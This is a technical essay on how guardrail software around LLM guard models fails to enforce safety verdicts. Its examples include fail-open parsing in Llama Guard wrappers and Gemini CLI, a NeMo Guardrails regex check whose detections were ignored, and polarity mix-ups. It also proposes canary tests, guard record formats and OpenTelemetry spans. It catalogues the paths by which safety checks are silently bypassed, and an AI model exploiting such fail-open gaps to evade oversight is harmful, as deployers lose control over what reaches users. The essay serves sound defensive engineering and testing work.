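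For Llama Guard, the library's *Llama Guard* page gives a simpler rule. `valid` is false if the generated text contains "unsafe" and true otherwise. Applied as written, the rule gives these results:

| Generated text | `valid` |
|---|---|
| "safe" | True |
| "unsafe", then "S11" | False |
| Nothing | True |
| "S11" alone | True |
| "I can't help with that." | True |
| "This is not unsafe." | False |

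An empty reply therefore counts as a pass. So does a category code on its own, even though a code should appear only after "unsafe". The developers may have searched for "unsafe" because a search for "safe" would also match "unsafe". Comparing the whole first line with "safe" and "unsafe" avoids that problem and treats any other reply as unreadable.

Llama Guard's training makes other outputs unlikely in normal use, but a server fault, the wrong template or the wrong model could produce them. The library keeps the raw text in its `explanation` field, so a deployer can require that text to begin with "safe" before accepting a pass, but an application that reads only `valid` can't make this check.

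Testing guards on harmless prompts is common, but it would make this fault look like an improvement. The library's page reports that Llama Guard wrongly rejects 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. If Llama Guard returned nothing, that rate would fall to zero. A broken WildGuard would reject every prompt, and the tester would notice at once. A test of whether a guard is working therefore needs at least one message that the guard should block.

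Even when the guard fails closed, a program that reads only `valid` can't distinguish a parse failure from a real violation. A customer who asks about opening hours may get a refusal meant for harmful requests, and the pharmacy's records will show a violation. The `parse_failure` mark identifies these cases, and an application could use it to apologise and try again.

### Missing checks in AI agents

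Guards are one case of a wider problem, in which a program hands a decision to a language model and has to interpret the model's reply. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including coding agents and personal assistants. They examined 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

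Each call site needs what they call a contract, a set of conditions that the program should enforce before the call, in the request and after the reply. For example, a program that asks a model to choose a tool should check that the chosen tool was on the list. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues needed an independent idea of what each site ought to check. They used four AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

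1. The first agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, but not how the program did it.
2. The second read only that description and worked out which conditions the program should enforce.
3. The third read only the code and listed the conditions that the program did enforce.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements in all. They checked all of the work in most steps, but only a sample in the two largest.

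Programs enforced 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions only partly, too weakly, too late or not at all. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every condition. Programs tended to check whether a reply had the right form, not whether its content was acceptable.

Ten patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps, or 99%.

| Pattern | What the program does | Gaps | Systems |
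|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | Calls the model without checking the input | 330 | 34 |
| Unchecked content | Accepts a reply without checking its substance | 253 | 34 |
| Partial format check | Checks only part of the reply's format | 249 | 32 |
| Underspecified prompt | Leaves part of the task out of the prompt | 242 | 32 |
| Fail-open handling | Replaces an invalid reply with a default | 146 | 30 |
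| Unvalidated action | Runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 28 |
| Path-dependent check | Checks on the main path but not on others | 101 | 28 |
| Faulty request assembly | Alters the input or doesn't separate untrusted text | 93 | 27 |
| Over-broad authority | Gives the model more tools than the task needs | 90 | 27 |
| Prompt-only check | Asks the model to follow a rule that code should check | 43 | 12 |

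Fail-open handling makes up only 9% of the gaps but accounts for 57 of the 130 "conflicting" ones (44%), where the program permits what the contract forbids. STORM, a research assistant, asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a user's topic is appropriate. Its code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a refusal to answer, or "no" without the capital, counts as approval. The any-guardrail rule for Llama Guard has the same flaw.

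These figures describe model calls in general, not guards. Programs used the model's classification or score to decide what to do next at only 50 of the 496 sites. The expected conditions also depend on judgement, though the reviewers assessed them without seeing the code and agreed closely.

The study gives weaker evidence that fail-open handling leads to successful attacks. Weng and colleagues found 290 gaps through which a bad reply could cause real harm. Of these, 23 were cases of fail-open handling, but fixing that handling would have narrowed the attack in only one case and stopped it in none. Their screening left out faults in shared parsing and retry code, where fail-open handling often occurs, and faults that appear only with non-default settings, so the low number isn't evidence that optional safety checks are sound.

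The coding agent Gemini CLI has one such optional check. Before the agent runs a tool, a model checks whether the action complies with a security policy and should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The function that calls the model can finish in six ways, five of which allow the action. These include a failed request, an empty reply and a reply that isn't in the expected format. Every failure ends in approval, and only a readable reply can lead to a denial, though most checks presumably do get a readable reply.

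Gemini CLI also has two later guards that fail closed if a checker reports an error. They never act on these failures, because the function has already turned each one into an ordinary "allow". If the function reported the error instead, the guards could block the action.

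## Correct detections that never reach the decision

A guard can correctly report a problem and still make no difference because the software around it doesn't act on the report. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes a reply that contains a dangerous dose. The guard correctly returns 0.95, but the customer still sees the reply. This differs from the failure of a weak guard, which might score the reply at 0.02 and let it through, and from that of a crashed guard, which returns nothing and which some wrappers treat as having approved the reply.

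The chance that a harmful reply is blocked is a product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the step before it succeeded:

$$P(\text{block})=P(\text{guard receives the text})\times P(\text{guard detects it})\times P(\text{software acts})$$

Suppose the guard receives 95% of harmful replies and detects 80% of those, but the wrapper ignores detections in streamed replies, which are 30% of the total. The pharmacy then blocks about 53% of harmful replies. A guard that detects 90% would raise this to about 60%, while repairing the wrapper instead would raise it to 76%.

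### The missing mapping in NeMo Guardrails

Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a fault of this kind in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. It affected a check that searches text for forbidden patterns, such as card numbers, using regular expressions (regex). The check was fairly new, since NVIDIA added it in version 0.21.0, from March 2026. The fault worked like this:

1. The chatbot's output contained text that matched a forbidden pattern.
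2. The detector found the match and returned a small dictionary of results, in which `is_match` was true.
3. NeMo needed an output mapping, which is a function that turns a detector's result into "block" or "don't block". The regex check didn't have one.
4. NeMo let the output through.

The repair added the mapping, a short function in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions* that returns true, meaning "block", when the detector finds a match. Liao ran the same test on the repaired version, and NeMo blocked the output.

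The reason for step 4 is probably the default NeMo used when a check had no mapping of its own. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, the default treated true as "allowed" and blocked any number below 0.5. It allowed every other type of result, including dictionaries. Whether a check without a mapping blocked content therefore depended on the form of the detector's result.

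| Detector's result for forbidden text | Its result for harmless text | What the default did |
|---|---|---|
| True ("found") | False | Allowed the forbidden text, blocked the harmless text |
| A risk score of 0.9 | A risk score of 0.1 | Allowed the forbidden text, blocked the harmless text |
| A dictionary with `is_match` true | A dictionary with `is_match` false | Allowed both |

A developer would soon notice either of the first two faults, because the chatbot would refuse ordinary requests. The dictionary fault was harder to notice, because harmless replies still went through and the detector's own output was correct.

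A mapping doesn't fully prevent this. In version 0.18 of NVIDIA's content-safety check, the mapping looks up a field called `allowed` and defaults to true if the field is missing. If a developer renamed the field in the check but not in the mapping, every unsafe reply would pass.

NeMo had an earlier fault that sounds similar. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the project's release history, lists a fix in version 0.18.0 to make sure a stop flag "is set for policy violations in parallel rails". The entry suggests that when several checks ran at once, one could detect a violation without stopping the conversation.

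NeMo 0.24.0 replaced output mappings with `RailOutcome` results, and NVIDIA says the software no longer infers a decision from a boolean, number or dictionary. NeMo still doesn't apply rewrites to streamed replies. If the pharmacy has a check that returns a reply with patients' names removed, the streamed reply will still contain them.

### Eighteen repaired faults

Liao looked for similar faults in public repairs to other software for building AI applications. One search for terms related to monitors and failures produced 195 issues and proposed code changes, and Liao found other candidates through issue discussions and code histories. A candidate counted only if it met six conditions:

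1. Liao could identify the version just before the repair and the repaired version.
2. There was evidence that the developers intended the safety check to cover the affected path.
3. The test put a known piece of forbidden content only in the part of the data that the repair concerned.
4. The older version ran the relevant monitoring code.
5. The older version failed to see the content or failed to act on it.
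6. The repaired version saw it or acted on it.

The second condition matters because a new safety feature also makes software block more than before. The main evidence of intent was an existing test or test fixture in eight cases and a developers' discussion in five. Liao excluded crashes and cases where the older version had failed closed.

Eighteen cases from 11 project groups passed. Twelve were in Python, four in TypeScript, one in Java and one in C#/.NET. LiteLLM had four of the cases and NeMo had two. Liao sorted the cases by the first point where the path from evidence to decision broke.

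| Family | What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence was attached to a different object from the one the check read | 5 | The Invariant policy analyser matched a forbidden tool call, then discarded the match because the call lacked a "pending" mark |
| Adapter | A positive result didn't lead to an action | 5 | NeMo's regex check |
| Authority | Two fields described the same event and the check relied on the wrong one | 4 | A harmless text field accompanied a forbidden tool call |
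| Surface | The software handled a new kind of content that the check didn't examine | 4 | A check read text messages but not images |

The paper's abstract describes the problem as evidence that is "already recognized yet disconnected from enforcement". That description fits the five adapter cases and the Invariant case, but a check that never examined an image is a gap in coverage. The paper therefore documents fewer cases of correct detections being ignored than the headline figure of 18.

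In nine of the 18 cases, the older version already had a safety check meant to cover the path. These nine are the clearest failures, and four are adapter cases. In another eight, an existing policy should have covered a new format, though some developers might call that gap a missing feature. Liao classed the last case separately because the evidence didn't fit either group.

Fourteen cases affected enforcement. In five, the older version failed to block, filter or rewrite content. In three, an agent continued past a point where it should have stopped or asked a person. In six, a safety hook, usage limit or policy update didn't take effect. The other four cases affected only the evidence available to an evaluator, a safety prompt or a monitoring channel. Liao demonstrated these effects with planted test content, so the study doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

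The study also can't show how common the failure is, because it started from faults that somebody had noticed, repaired and made public. That leaves out faults nobody noticed and repairs to private wrappers, which companies have no reason to publish. On the other hand, the study searched for words related to failures, so such repairs are more common in its sample than among code changes in general.

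Two smaller samples give a rough sense of that second effect. Liao found no confirmed cases among 55 randomly chosen code changes. A later search, with rules fixed in advance, found one new case among 300 recently closed proposals (186 of them accepted), with three more still under investigation. Even a precise rate per code change wouldn't give the share of deployments affected, because a fault can reach thousands of applications through a popular library or sit in an option that nobody uses.

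None of the 18 cases shows that an update broke a working check, either. Liao compared the version just before each repair with the repaired one, so the check may have been faulty from the start.

### When "yes" means danger

Software can also act on the opposite of a correct verdict, just as a developer can mistake a safety score for a risk score. A verdict's polarity is which of its two values means danger.

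NeMo's checks use "yes" with opposite meanings. In NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, a language model answers "yes" if a user's message or a chatbot's reply should be blocked. In a separate fact-checking task, "yes" means that the evidence supports the reply, so the reply can go out.

The same parser, `is_content_safe`, can read both answers. It always treats "yes" as unsafe, so the fact-checker reverses the parser's result and turns it into an accuracy score. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.self_check.facts.actions*, the fact-checker blocks a reply if that score is below 0.5.

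NVIDIA's documentation page *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* contradicts itself about what the `is_content_safe` parser returns. One passage reads "If is_content_safe returns False (content is safe)", but a few lines later the page describes the return value as "True if safe, False otherwise".

NeMo's content-safety check reads values in this format, and its source code supports the second description. In version 0.18, the code stores the first value as `is_safe` and then copies it into `allowed`. If true means safe, the two kinds of check work as follows.

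| Model's answer | Parser's value | Input or output check | Fact-check score after reversal | Fact-check decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | True | Allow | 0.0 | Block |
| "Yes" | False | Block | 1.0 | Allow |
| Nothing | False | Block | 1.0 | Allow |

The last row treats an empty answer as unsafe, which is a cautious default, but the reversal turns it into a perfect accuracy score. NVIDIA's documentation confirms that the fact-checker's scoring would accept empty output, and says the check therefore explicitly returns 0.0 in that case. It describes this for models that use up their token limit before writing a visible answer, which can easily happen with a model that reasons first.

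A reversal that affects every answer is easy to notice, but one that affects only empty answers could go unnoticed for months. Developers can avoid both by using named values such as "allow" and "block", as NeMo now does.

### Testing with a harmless marker

Liao's method for confirming cases also works as a routine test. A tester sends a harmless marker that the guard is set to forbid, then checks whether the guard detected it and whether the final decision changed. Liao calls this a canary contract. The contract specifies the two software versions to compare, the safety check that should apply, where to put the marker, and the expected detection result and final decision.

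The marker should appear only in the part of the data under test. If a tester puts it in both the user's message and a tool call, the guard may catch it in the message, and the tester may not notice that nothing checks the tool call. The test doesn't need a strong jailbreak prompt, because it checks the path to the decision, not the guard's ability to recognise difficult cases.

A deployer can run a simpler version on the software it already uses. In this pseudocode, `LONG_SAFE_TEXT` is several hundred words about opening hours.

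```text
MARKER = "zx-canary-41"      # the guard is set to forbid this string

for route in [whole_reply, streamed_reply, tool_call]:
    for add_marker in [false, true]:
        text = LONG_SAFE_TEXT
        if add_marker:
            text = text + MARKER

        run = send_through_application(deployed_config, route, text)

        assert run.guard_completed
        assert run.guard_found_marker == add_marker

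        if add_marker:
            assert run.decision == "block"
            assert run.blocking_rule == "marker rule"
            assert MARKER not in run.delivered_content
        else:
            assert run.decision == "allow"
```

In the NeMo regex case, the check that the guard found the marker would pass, but the check for a block would fail. The version of the test without the marker is just as important, because without it, an application that refuses everything would pass.

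The test checks the blocking rule because a refusal can have another cause. Pouyanpi (2026), in *test(recorded): add rails library coverage (5/5)*, a set of tests for NeMo, corrected a test that didn't distinguish between causes. That test supplied evidence to the fact-checker in the wrong format, which caused a crash after the fact-checking model had answered. NeMo returned its refusal for internal errors, and the test had stored that refusal as the expected result of a successful fact-check, so fixing the crash would have made the test fail.

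Testing what the user receives catches decisions that come too late. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, NeMo by default sends each piece of a streamed reply to the user before checking it. If a check then blocks the piece, the stream ends with an error, but the user has already received the text, so a test that looked only for "block" would miss the problem.

The marker comes at the end of a long text because a guard may check the beginning properly and miss the rest. *fix* (nac7, 2026), a proposed repair to NeMo, describes a streaming fault that affected the regex check and several others. As each later piece of a reply arrived, the software gave these checks the text of the first piece again instead of the new text. A marker in the last sentence would therefore have reached the user, even though the checks would have caught it in the first.

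A pass shows that the application, in one configuration, detected one marker on each tested route and acted on it. It doesn't show that the guard recognises dangerous doses, that its threshold is sensible or that an untested route is safe. If the deployer has to add a special rule for the marker, the test also doesn't show that the other rules lead to a block.

Guard models are harder to test in this way than pattern matchers, because a made-up string isn't harmful and Llama Guard should classify it as safe. The tester can use a message that plainly breaks the guard's policy, but then a change in the model can make the test fail even though the wrapper works. The tester can also replace the guard with a stand-in that always returns "unsafe", and NVIDIA has provided stand-in models for such tests since version 0.22. A stand-in gives the same result every time, but the test won't detect whether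 the real guard returns a format that the parser can't read.

Recorded answers have a similar weakness. Pouyanpi's tests replayed stored responses from the guard model, whatever prompt NeMo sent. In one streaming test, NeMo should have sent the guard only the user's message, "hello", but it also sent the raw data structure around it, and the test still passed. An automated code reviewer noticed the malformed prompt in the recording, and Pouyanpi fixed the bug. The pharmacy could use recordings for quick daily tests and run the real guard before each release.

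### Whether a benchmark would notice

A benchmark of the guard model alone can't show whether the guard makes a difference in a deployed system, because the researchers send text directly to the guard and interpret its output with their own code. Artificial Analysis did this when it parsed every guard's output into a binary label. A guard could rank first in such a test while a deployer's wrapper ignored all of its detections.

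Ordinary software tests can miss the fault too. Liao compared several types of test on five of the cases, and the functional tests passed in all five because the application still worked normally. Finding the fault in NeMo's regex check and in a case from Haystack, another framework for building AI applications, required checking the decision as well as whether the guard had seen the evidence.

An end-to-end benchmark sends harmful messages through the whole application and records what comes out. It can catch the failure if it uses the deployed configuration. Results from a vendor's sample configuration may not apply, since the deployer may stream replies, run checks in parallel or use an older version of the library.

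An average detection rate can still hide a fault on a rare route. Suppose the pharmacy's guard detects 80% of harmful replies, but the wrapper ignores its detections in the 5% of replies that involve a tool. An end-to-end benchmark with the same mix of replies would show a detection rate of 76%. With 400 harmful test messages, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the pharmacy could easily attribute the drop to chance, whereas a test that sends a single marker through the tool route would fail every time.

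## What a guard interface should return

A test with a harmless marker works only if the tester can see the guard's result and the final decision separately. A wrapper that returns a single true-or-false value merges the two and drops most of the information a deployer needs to interpret either. The interface should return both separately, along with that information.

| What the interface should return | A fault it would expose |
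|---|---|
| A verdict, an uncertain result or an error, as separate types | Fiddler's guard times out, and LiteLLM receives the same `NONE` as for a harmless message |
| The score, its kind and its calibration status | A severity of 2 out of 7 becomes 0.29 and looks like a 29% chance |
| The threshold and who set it | A library's default of 0.5 stays in force at a pharmacy that needs 0.1 |
| The policy's identifier, version and hash | Someone renumbers the rules, and O2 in an old log now points to the wrong one |
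| The model version | A log contains only `omni-moderation-latest`, which can stand for different models |
| Coverage | Bedrock receives a PDF's title but not its contents |
| The action taken | NeMo's regex check finds a match, and the reply goes out anyway |
| The guard's original output | Llama Guard returns nothing, and the wrapper counts that as a pass |

A guard interface should return both a version number and a hash for the policy. Readers can use the version number to find the policy file and the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. The hash is needed because people can edit a policy without updating its version number, but any edit, even a stray space, changes the hash. The interface should also return a hash of the prompt template, since wrappers add their own instructions.

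The interface should also make clear which action it is reporting, because the guard's recommendation, the deployer's settings and what the user received can all differ. During a trial run, for example, a guard may recommend blocking a reply that the application is configured to send.

### Separating errors from verdicts

A wrapper can make errors hard to mistake for approvals by giving every result exactly one type:

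```text
Verdict     safe or unsafe
Uncertain   too close to the threshold, or a person must approve
Error       unreachable, timed out, unreadable answer, or nothing checked
```

Programmers call this a tagged union. The type determines which other fields exist, so an error has a reason but no verdict, and a program can't read "safe" from it by accident. Some languages help enforce this. In Rust, a `match` on the result won't compile if it leaves out the error case.

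A pair of booleans is weaker. OpenAI's Guardrails library for Python has one field for whether a guard found a problem, `tripwire_triggered`, and another for whether the guard failed to run, `execution_failed`. These fields allow a result that makes little sense, a failed check that also found a problem. As in Mend's library, a failed check looks like a pass unless the program reads `execution_failed`. OpenAI's library does require a failed result to include the original exception, which preserves the reason for the failure.

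OpenAI's API for generating replies comes closer to a tagged union. A developer can ask for moderation results along with a reply, and the response then has one result for the input and another for the output. According to OpenAI's current guide, either result can be an error with a message instead of a set of scores. The input check might succeed while the output check fails, so the application has to look at both.

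A program should also stop when the moderation results are missing or of a type it doesn't recognise, since neither is evidence that the text is safe. The guide's JavaScript example for one of its two APIs now stops if the results are missing, a check that an earlier copy of the example lacked. The earlier copy's Go example stops if it receives an unrecognised type. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who called the API directly reported finding the results somewhere other than the documented place. A program that looks in the wrong place finds no results, and it should treat that as an error.

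A separate error type doesn't help a developer who ignores it. In JavaScript, a field that doesn't exist counts as false in an `if` test. If a program skips the type check and tests only `flagged`, it will treat an error as unflagged text and show the reply.

Applications also need to check the result for each reply they show. When an application requests several alternative replies, OpenAI returns a list of output results in the same order as the replies. The guide's sample code requests one reply and checks the first result. A developer who keeps that code but requests three replies will check only one of them and may show all three.

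### What GuardrailOutput keeps

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library returns a `GuardrailOutput` object. Its overall verdict, `valid`, must be true or false, but most other fields can be empty. *Types* allows each category's `triggered` field to be true, false or empty. A guard that checked for violence but not self-harm could leave `triggered` empty for self-harm, but it would still have to return true or false for `valid`.

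The project's introductory page, *any-guardrail*, describes the `action` field as an advisory recommendation from the guard's provider, so an auditor who finds "block" there doesn't know whether the application blocked anything. The `spans` field gives the positions of flagged text, but not how much text the guard examined. A guard that flagged characters 40 to 60 may have examined the whole message or only its first hundred characters.

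A single verdict can also leave it unclear which text is being judged. WildGuard judges a user's request and the chatbot's reply together, and any-guardrail's *WildGuard* page says that `valid` is false if either is harmful. If a customer asks for a lethal dose and the chatbot replies with a helpline number, `valid` is false because of the request, even though the reply is appropriate. An application that uses `valid` to decide whether to send the reply would withhold the helpline number. The interface should therefore label each verdict with the text it applies to, as OpenAI does by returning separate results for input and output.

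The library's strengths are its `raw` field, which can hold the guard's unaltered response, and its published schema for the whole object. Developers can pin the schema to a release, so someone reading an old log can look up what each field meant at the time.

### The OpenTelemetry proposals

An application can record a guard's result in a different format from the one it receives, but a common format for records would let one monitoring tool read the output of many guards. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains the most widely used standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a database query, with named attributes. Spans can contain other spans, so a reader can follow a request through a system. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions fix the attributes' names so that different companies' tools can read them.

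In December 2025, pull request 3233 in OpenTelemetry's semantic-conventions repository proposed a span for guardrails. Discussion of the draft raised four design questions whose answers affect how much of a guard's result is preserved.

There is a strong case for identifying the guard separately from the policy it applies. A pharmacy, for example, may run the same rules on two guards, or two sets of rules on one guard. If the guard and the policy shared a single name, the pharmacy couldn't tell which of them had changed.

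A guard can return its verdict as a boolean or as one of three named values. Named values avoid confusion over whether "true" means safe or dangerous, and the third value can mark a close call. If that value also covers crashes, a deployer can't tell how often each happens.

A continuous score would let deployers test other thresholds on old records. But a shared score field would also need a label for the kind of score it holds. Otherwise, one guard would fill it with a probability and another with a severity, which is the problem with any-guardrail's score field.

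Recording the policy's mode, which could be monitor, warn or enforce, helps show whether the guard's recommendation was carried out. If Uber's guard recommends blocking 50 replies while a new policy is in monitor mode, someone reading a record without the mode could wrongly conclude that 50 customers received refusals.

A second proposal, pull request 3336, is narrower and records outcomes without policy logic or scoring details. Fewer fields are easier to agree on, and almost any guard could fill them in. An investigator could use them to count blocks and notice a sudden rise, but couldn't tell from them whether someone had changed the policy, lowered the threshold or replaced the model. A full record would preserve those details, and anyone who needed only the outcome could still extract it.

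*OTEP* (2026), by the developer eeee2345, proposes a third design, for software that detects attacks on AI agents. It has five attributes: the rule that matched, the rule set and its version (such as "atr@v2.1.3"), the severity, the action, and an optional identifier for linking related records. The action can be allow, block, warn or ask, and is required whenever a detector evaluated an operation. Users could therefore distinguish a detector that ran and found nothing, which would record "allow", from one that never ran, which would record no action. The design has no score, threshold or error value.

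eeee2345 left open whether "warn" and "ask" should be separate. For the pharmacy they clearly should be, because a warning lets the message through while a question holds it until somebody answers. Another developer objected to the named products in the proposal, on the grounds that a standard shouldn't seem to favour one set of rules. The proposal closed on the day it opened, 16 May 2026, after an OpenTelemetry member explained that the discussion belonged in a different repository.

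That repository now holds all of OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the old pages are no longer maintained, so the December draft would have to move there before it could become part of the standard. The published releases show no official convention from either of the two pull requests. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes what versions 1.37 to 1.41 added for generative AI, such as a span for creating an agent, and lists no guardrail span. TrueFoundry reported in August 2026 that the new repository was still in development and had no official release.

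### Guardrail spans already in use

There is no standard yet, but Microsoft's OpenTelemetry software already includes a guardrail span whose fields closely follow the December draft. The only required fields are the decision and the type of content being checked, such as a message to the model or a tool call. Optional fields record the guard and its version, the policy and its version, and a hash of the input.

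A guard can attach several findings to the span, each with its own policy. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a category and a severity, and allows a score from 0 to 1. A separate severity field is better than one number for both severity and confidence, but some of the benefit is lost because the score is described as "risk/confidence". If a guard gives a 95% probability that a message contains a mild insult, the score could reasonably be 0.95 for confidence or 0.2 for risk.

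The order of events in Microsoft's sample program creates a subtler problem:

1. The program describes the check and sets the decision to "allow".
2. It starts the span and runs the guard.
3. It records a finding of hate speech with high severity and a score of 0.95.
4. It changes the decision to "deny".

If the guard crashes during step 2, the program never reaches step 4 and the span may keep its "allow". Microsoft's JavaScript version has a separate method that can record the error, but anyone who counts decisions without also checking for errors will count the crash as a pass. Setting the initial decision to "pending" would avoid this.

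The span can also be lost before it reaches a dashboard. Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing companies' AI agents, accepts spans for four operations: invoking an agent, executing a tool, chatting and sending output messages. According to Microsoft's June 2026 reference, the service drops spans with any other operation name. The guardrail span's class is called `ApplyGuardrailScope`, and if its operation name is similar, Agent 365 would drop the span. Microsoft may have changed this since, so a deployer should check that a test span arrives before relying on the records.

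NVIDIA's *Span Reference* for NeMo Guardrails describes one span for the whole request and, inside it, a span for each rail, each action that a rail runs and each call to a model. The model spans are useful because they record the name of the model requested and, if the provider returns it, the name of the model that answered. These can differ, for example when the request uses an alias and the provider returns a dated version.

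On IORails, the newer of NeMo's two engines, a rail that blocks sets `rail.stop` to true, and a rail that passes leaves the field empty. In both cases, the span shows that the rail ran. But an exception marks the span as an error only if it propagates out of the span, so a rail that catches its own exception and lets the text through would look like any other pass. The reason for a block appears only if the deployer has chosen to record message content, and no field holds the score, the threshold or the policy version.

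Both companies' spans depend on settings outside the guard. If a developer turns on tracing in NeMo but hasn't configured the part of OpenTelemetry that collects spans, the software silently discards them all. An empty dashboard could mean either that no rail blocked anything or that no spans arrived.

### The designs compared

The table shows how far three of these designs meet the requirements. The last column uses Microsoft's published fields because they are the version of the December draft that a deployer can install.

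| Requirement | any-guardrail's `GuardrailOutput` | OpenAI's inline moderation | Microsoft's guardrail span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, uncertainty and error kept apart | No. `valid` is true or false | Partly. Errors have a type, uncertainty doesn't | Partly. Errors need a separate entry |
| Score, kind and calibration | Partly. An optional score without a kind | Partly. A "confidence" for each category, without calibration status | Partly. Severity is separate, but the score is "risk/confidence" |
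| Threshold and who set it | No | No | No |
| Policy identifier, version and hash | No | No. Fixed category names only | Partly. Identifier and version, but no hash of the policy |
| Model version | Partly. An optional model name | Partly. The application knows the name it requested, often an alias | Partly. An optional guard version |
| Coverage | No. Flagged positions only | Partly. Input and output are separate, and each category lists text or image | Partly. Content type and a hash of the input |
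| Action taken | No. A recommendation only | No. The application decides | Partly. The decision, and whether the guard changed the content |
| Original output | Yes, in `raw` | Yes. The application receives OpenAI's own result | No |

None of the three has a field for the threshold. Adding one to any-guardrail would be a small change, because the library often applies the threshold itself and so already has the value. OpenAI would have to disclose thresholds it now keeps private. If it prefers not to, it could return "set by provider, not disclosed", so that the deployer would know a hidden threshold exists.

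Developers can already put a threshold in the `extra` field of `GuardrailOutput`, which holds anything specific to one guard, but they might name it differently. If one guard used `threshold` and another used `cutoff`, a program that works with both would have to know each name.

The actions are missing partly because the API provider can't see them. OpenAI generates the reply before the application sees the moderation results, and only the application can record whether the customer then received the reply. A complete guard record therefore needs entries from several layers. The guard supplies its output, the wrapper supplies the policy, threshold and coverage, and the application adds the action after carrying it out.

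### A guard record for the pharmacy

Here is a record for the customer who asked the pharmacy's chatbot how many sleeping tablets are dangerous. All names and values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "format": "guard-record/1",
  "request_id": "req-20481",
  "time": "2026-12-03T21:14:08Z",
  "result": { "type": "verdict", "value": "safe" },
  "score": {
    "value": 0.30,
    "kind": "probability of a violation",
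    "category": "self-harm",
    "calibration": {
      "status": "calibrated",
      "method": "temperature 2.0",
      "data": "pharmacy-labels-2026-10"
    }
  },
  "threshold": {
    "value": 0.5,
    "unsafe_if": "score is above value",
    "set_by": "wrapper default"
  },
  "policy": {
    "id": "pharmacy-input",
    "version": "12",
    "sha256": "9c41...e07b"
  },
  "model": {
    "name": "example-guard",
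    "version": "2026-09-15",
    "template_sha256": "d07a...31f6"
  },
  "coverage": {
    "target": "user message",
    "messages_checked": [1],
    "messages_in_conversation": 1,
    "skipped": [],
    "text_sha256": "52be...a913"
  },
  "action": {
    "mode": "enforce",
    "taken": "sent to main model",
    "recorded_by": "pharmacy-chatbot 3.2"
  },
  "original_output": {
    "text": "safe",
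    "first_token_logits": { "safe": 4.20, "unsafe": 2.51 }
  }
}
```

The old interface returned only "allowed" to the pharmacy. This record shows that the score was 0.30 and that the wrapper, not the pharmacy, set the threshold. The pharmacy can now change the threshold to the 0.1 it needs.

The pharmacy can also test a new threshold before adopting it. Because the scores are already in the records, a short program can apply the threshold to last month's messages without running the guard again. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the program would list the 150 that move from "allow" to "block". A pharmacist could read them, find that 45 were harmful and 105 were not, and the pharmacy could then decide whether the extra refusals are worth it. If they aren't, it could mark scores from 0.1 to 0.5 as uncertain and have the pharmacist answer those customers. It could also add a helpline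 number to any reply where the self-harm score is above 0.1, which requires the category as well as the score.

The record looks different when the guard fails. Suppose the guard times out twice on the same question, and the pharmacy has decided to send a fixed message in such cases. These parts of the record would change:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "type": "error",
    "reason": "timeout",
    "attempts": 2
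  },
  "score": null,
  "action": {
    "mode": "enforce",
    "taken": "sent fixed helpline message",
    "rule": "on_error",
    "set_by": "pharmacy",
    "recorded_by": "pharmacy-chatbot 3.2"
  },
  "original_output": null
}
```

A dashboard can now count this as an outage rather than a violation or a pass. The policy and model entries would stay to record what the wrapper tried to run.

### What an auditor can reconstruct

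Six months later, an auditor investigates a complaint about the original conversation, in which the guard did return a verdict. With the record, the auditor can do the following:

1. Find the check by its request number. A developer in *New feature* recommends attaching the application's own request number to each moderation check and using it throughout the system, so that the later steps are traceable too.
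2. Open version 12 of the policy, compute its hash and confirm that nobody has edited the file since.
3. Recompute the score from the guard's original output. The two logits differ by 1.69, and the temperature of 2 halves that to 0.845, so the probability of a violation is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.845}}\approx 0.30$$

4. Compare 0.30 with the threshold of 0.5 and confirm that "safe" was the correct result under that setting.
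5. Check the coverage. The guard saw the only message in the conversation, so missing context can't explain the verdict.

The auditor can conclude that the software worked as configured and that the pharmacy had left the threshold at its default. If the logits had given a score of 0.70, the fault would have been in the wrapper. If the policy's hash hadn't matched, the auditor would have had to find the old file before deciding whether the verdict was correct.

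An auditor can't tell from the record whether 0.30 was a good estimate for that message, because that depends on how well the guard works and on the labelled messages used to fit the temperature. A hash lets the auditor confirm that a text is the one the guard received, but not recover the text if the pharmacy has deleted it. With a hosted guard, the record would usually have no logits, so the auditor couldn't recompute the score. The auditor also couldn't run the check again if the provider had retired the model.

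The record is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. In NeMo's regex fault, a record written by the detector alone might have contained "block" for a reply that reached the user. The application should therefore record the action taken, and a deployer should sometimes compare the records with what users received.

### Keeping the interface simple

Developers may object to an interface that returns forty lines of JSON, because they adopt libraries like any-guardrail for convenience. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* promises that people can try out guards "without having to concern themselves with the implementation details", which is a real benefit. A developer who has to study calibration before blocking a single message may decide to do without a guard.

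But the short answer and the full record don't have to compete. The library can return a simple action for the program to follow and keep the record beside it:

```python
result = guard.check(
    message,
    on_uncertain="review",
    on_error="block",
)

if result.action == "allow":
    answer(message)
elif result.action == "review":
    ask_pharmacist(message)
else:
    show_helpline()

save(result.record)
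```

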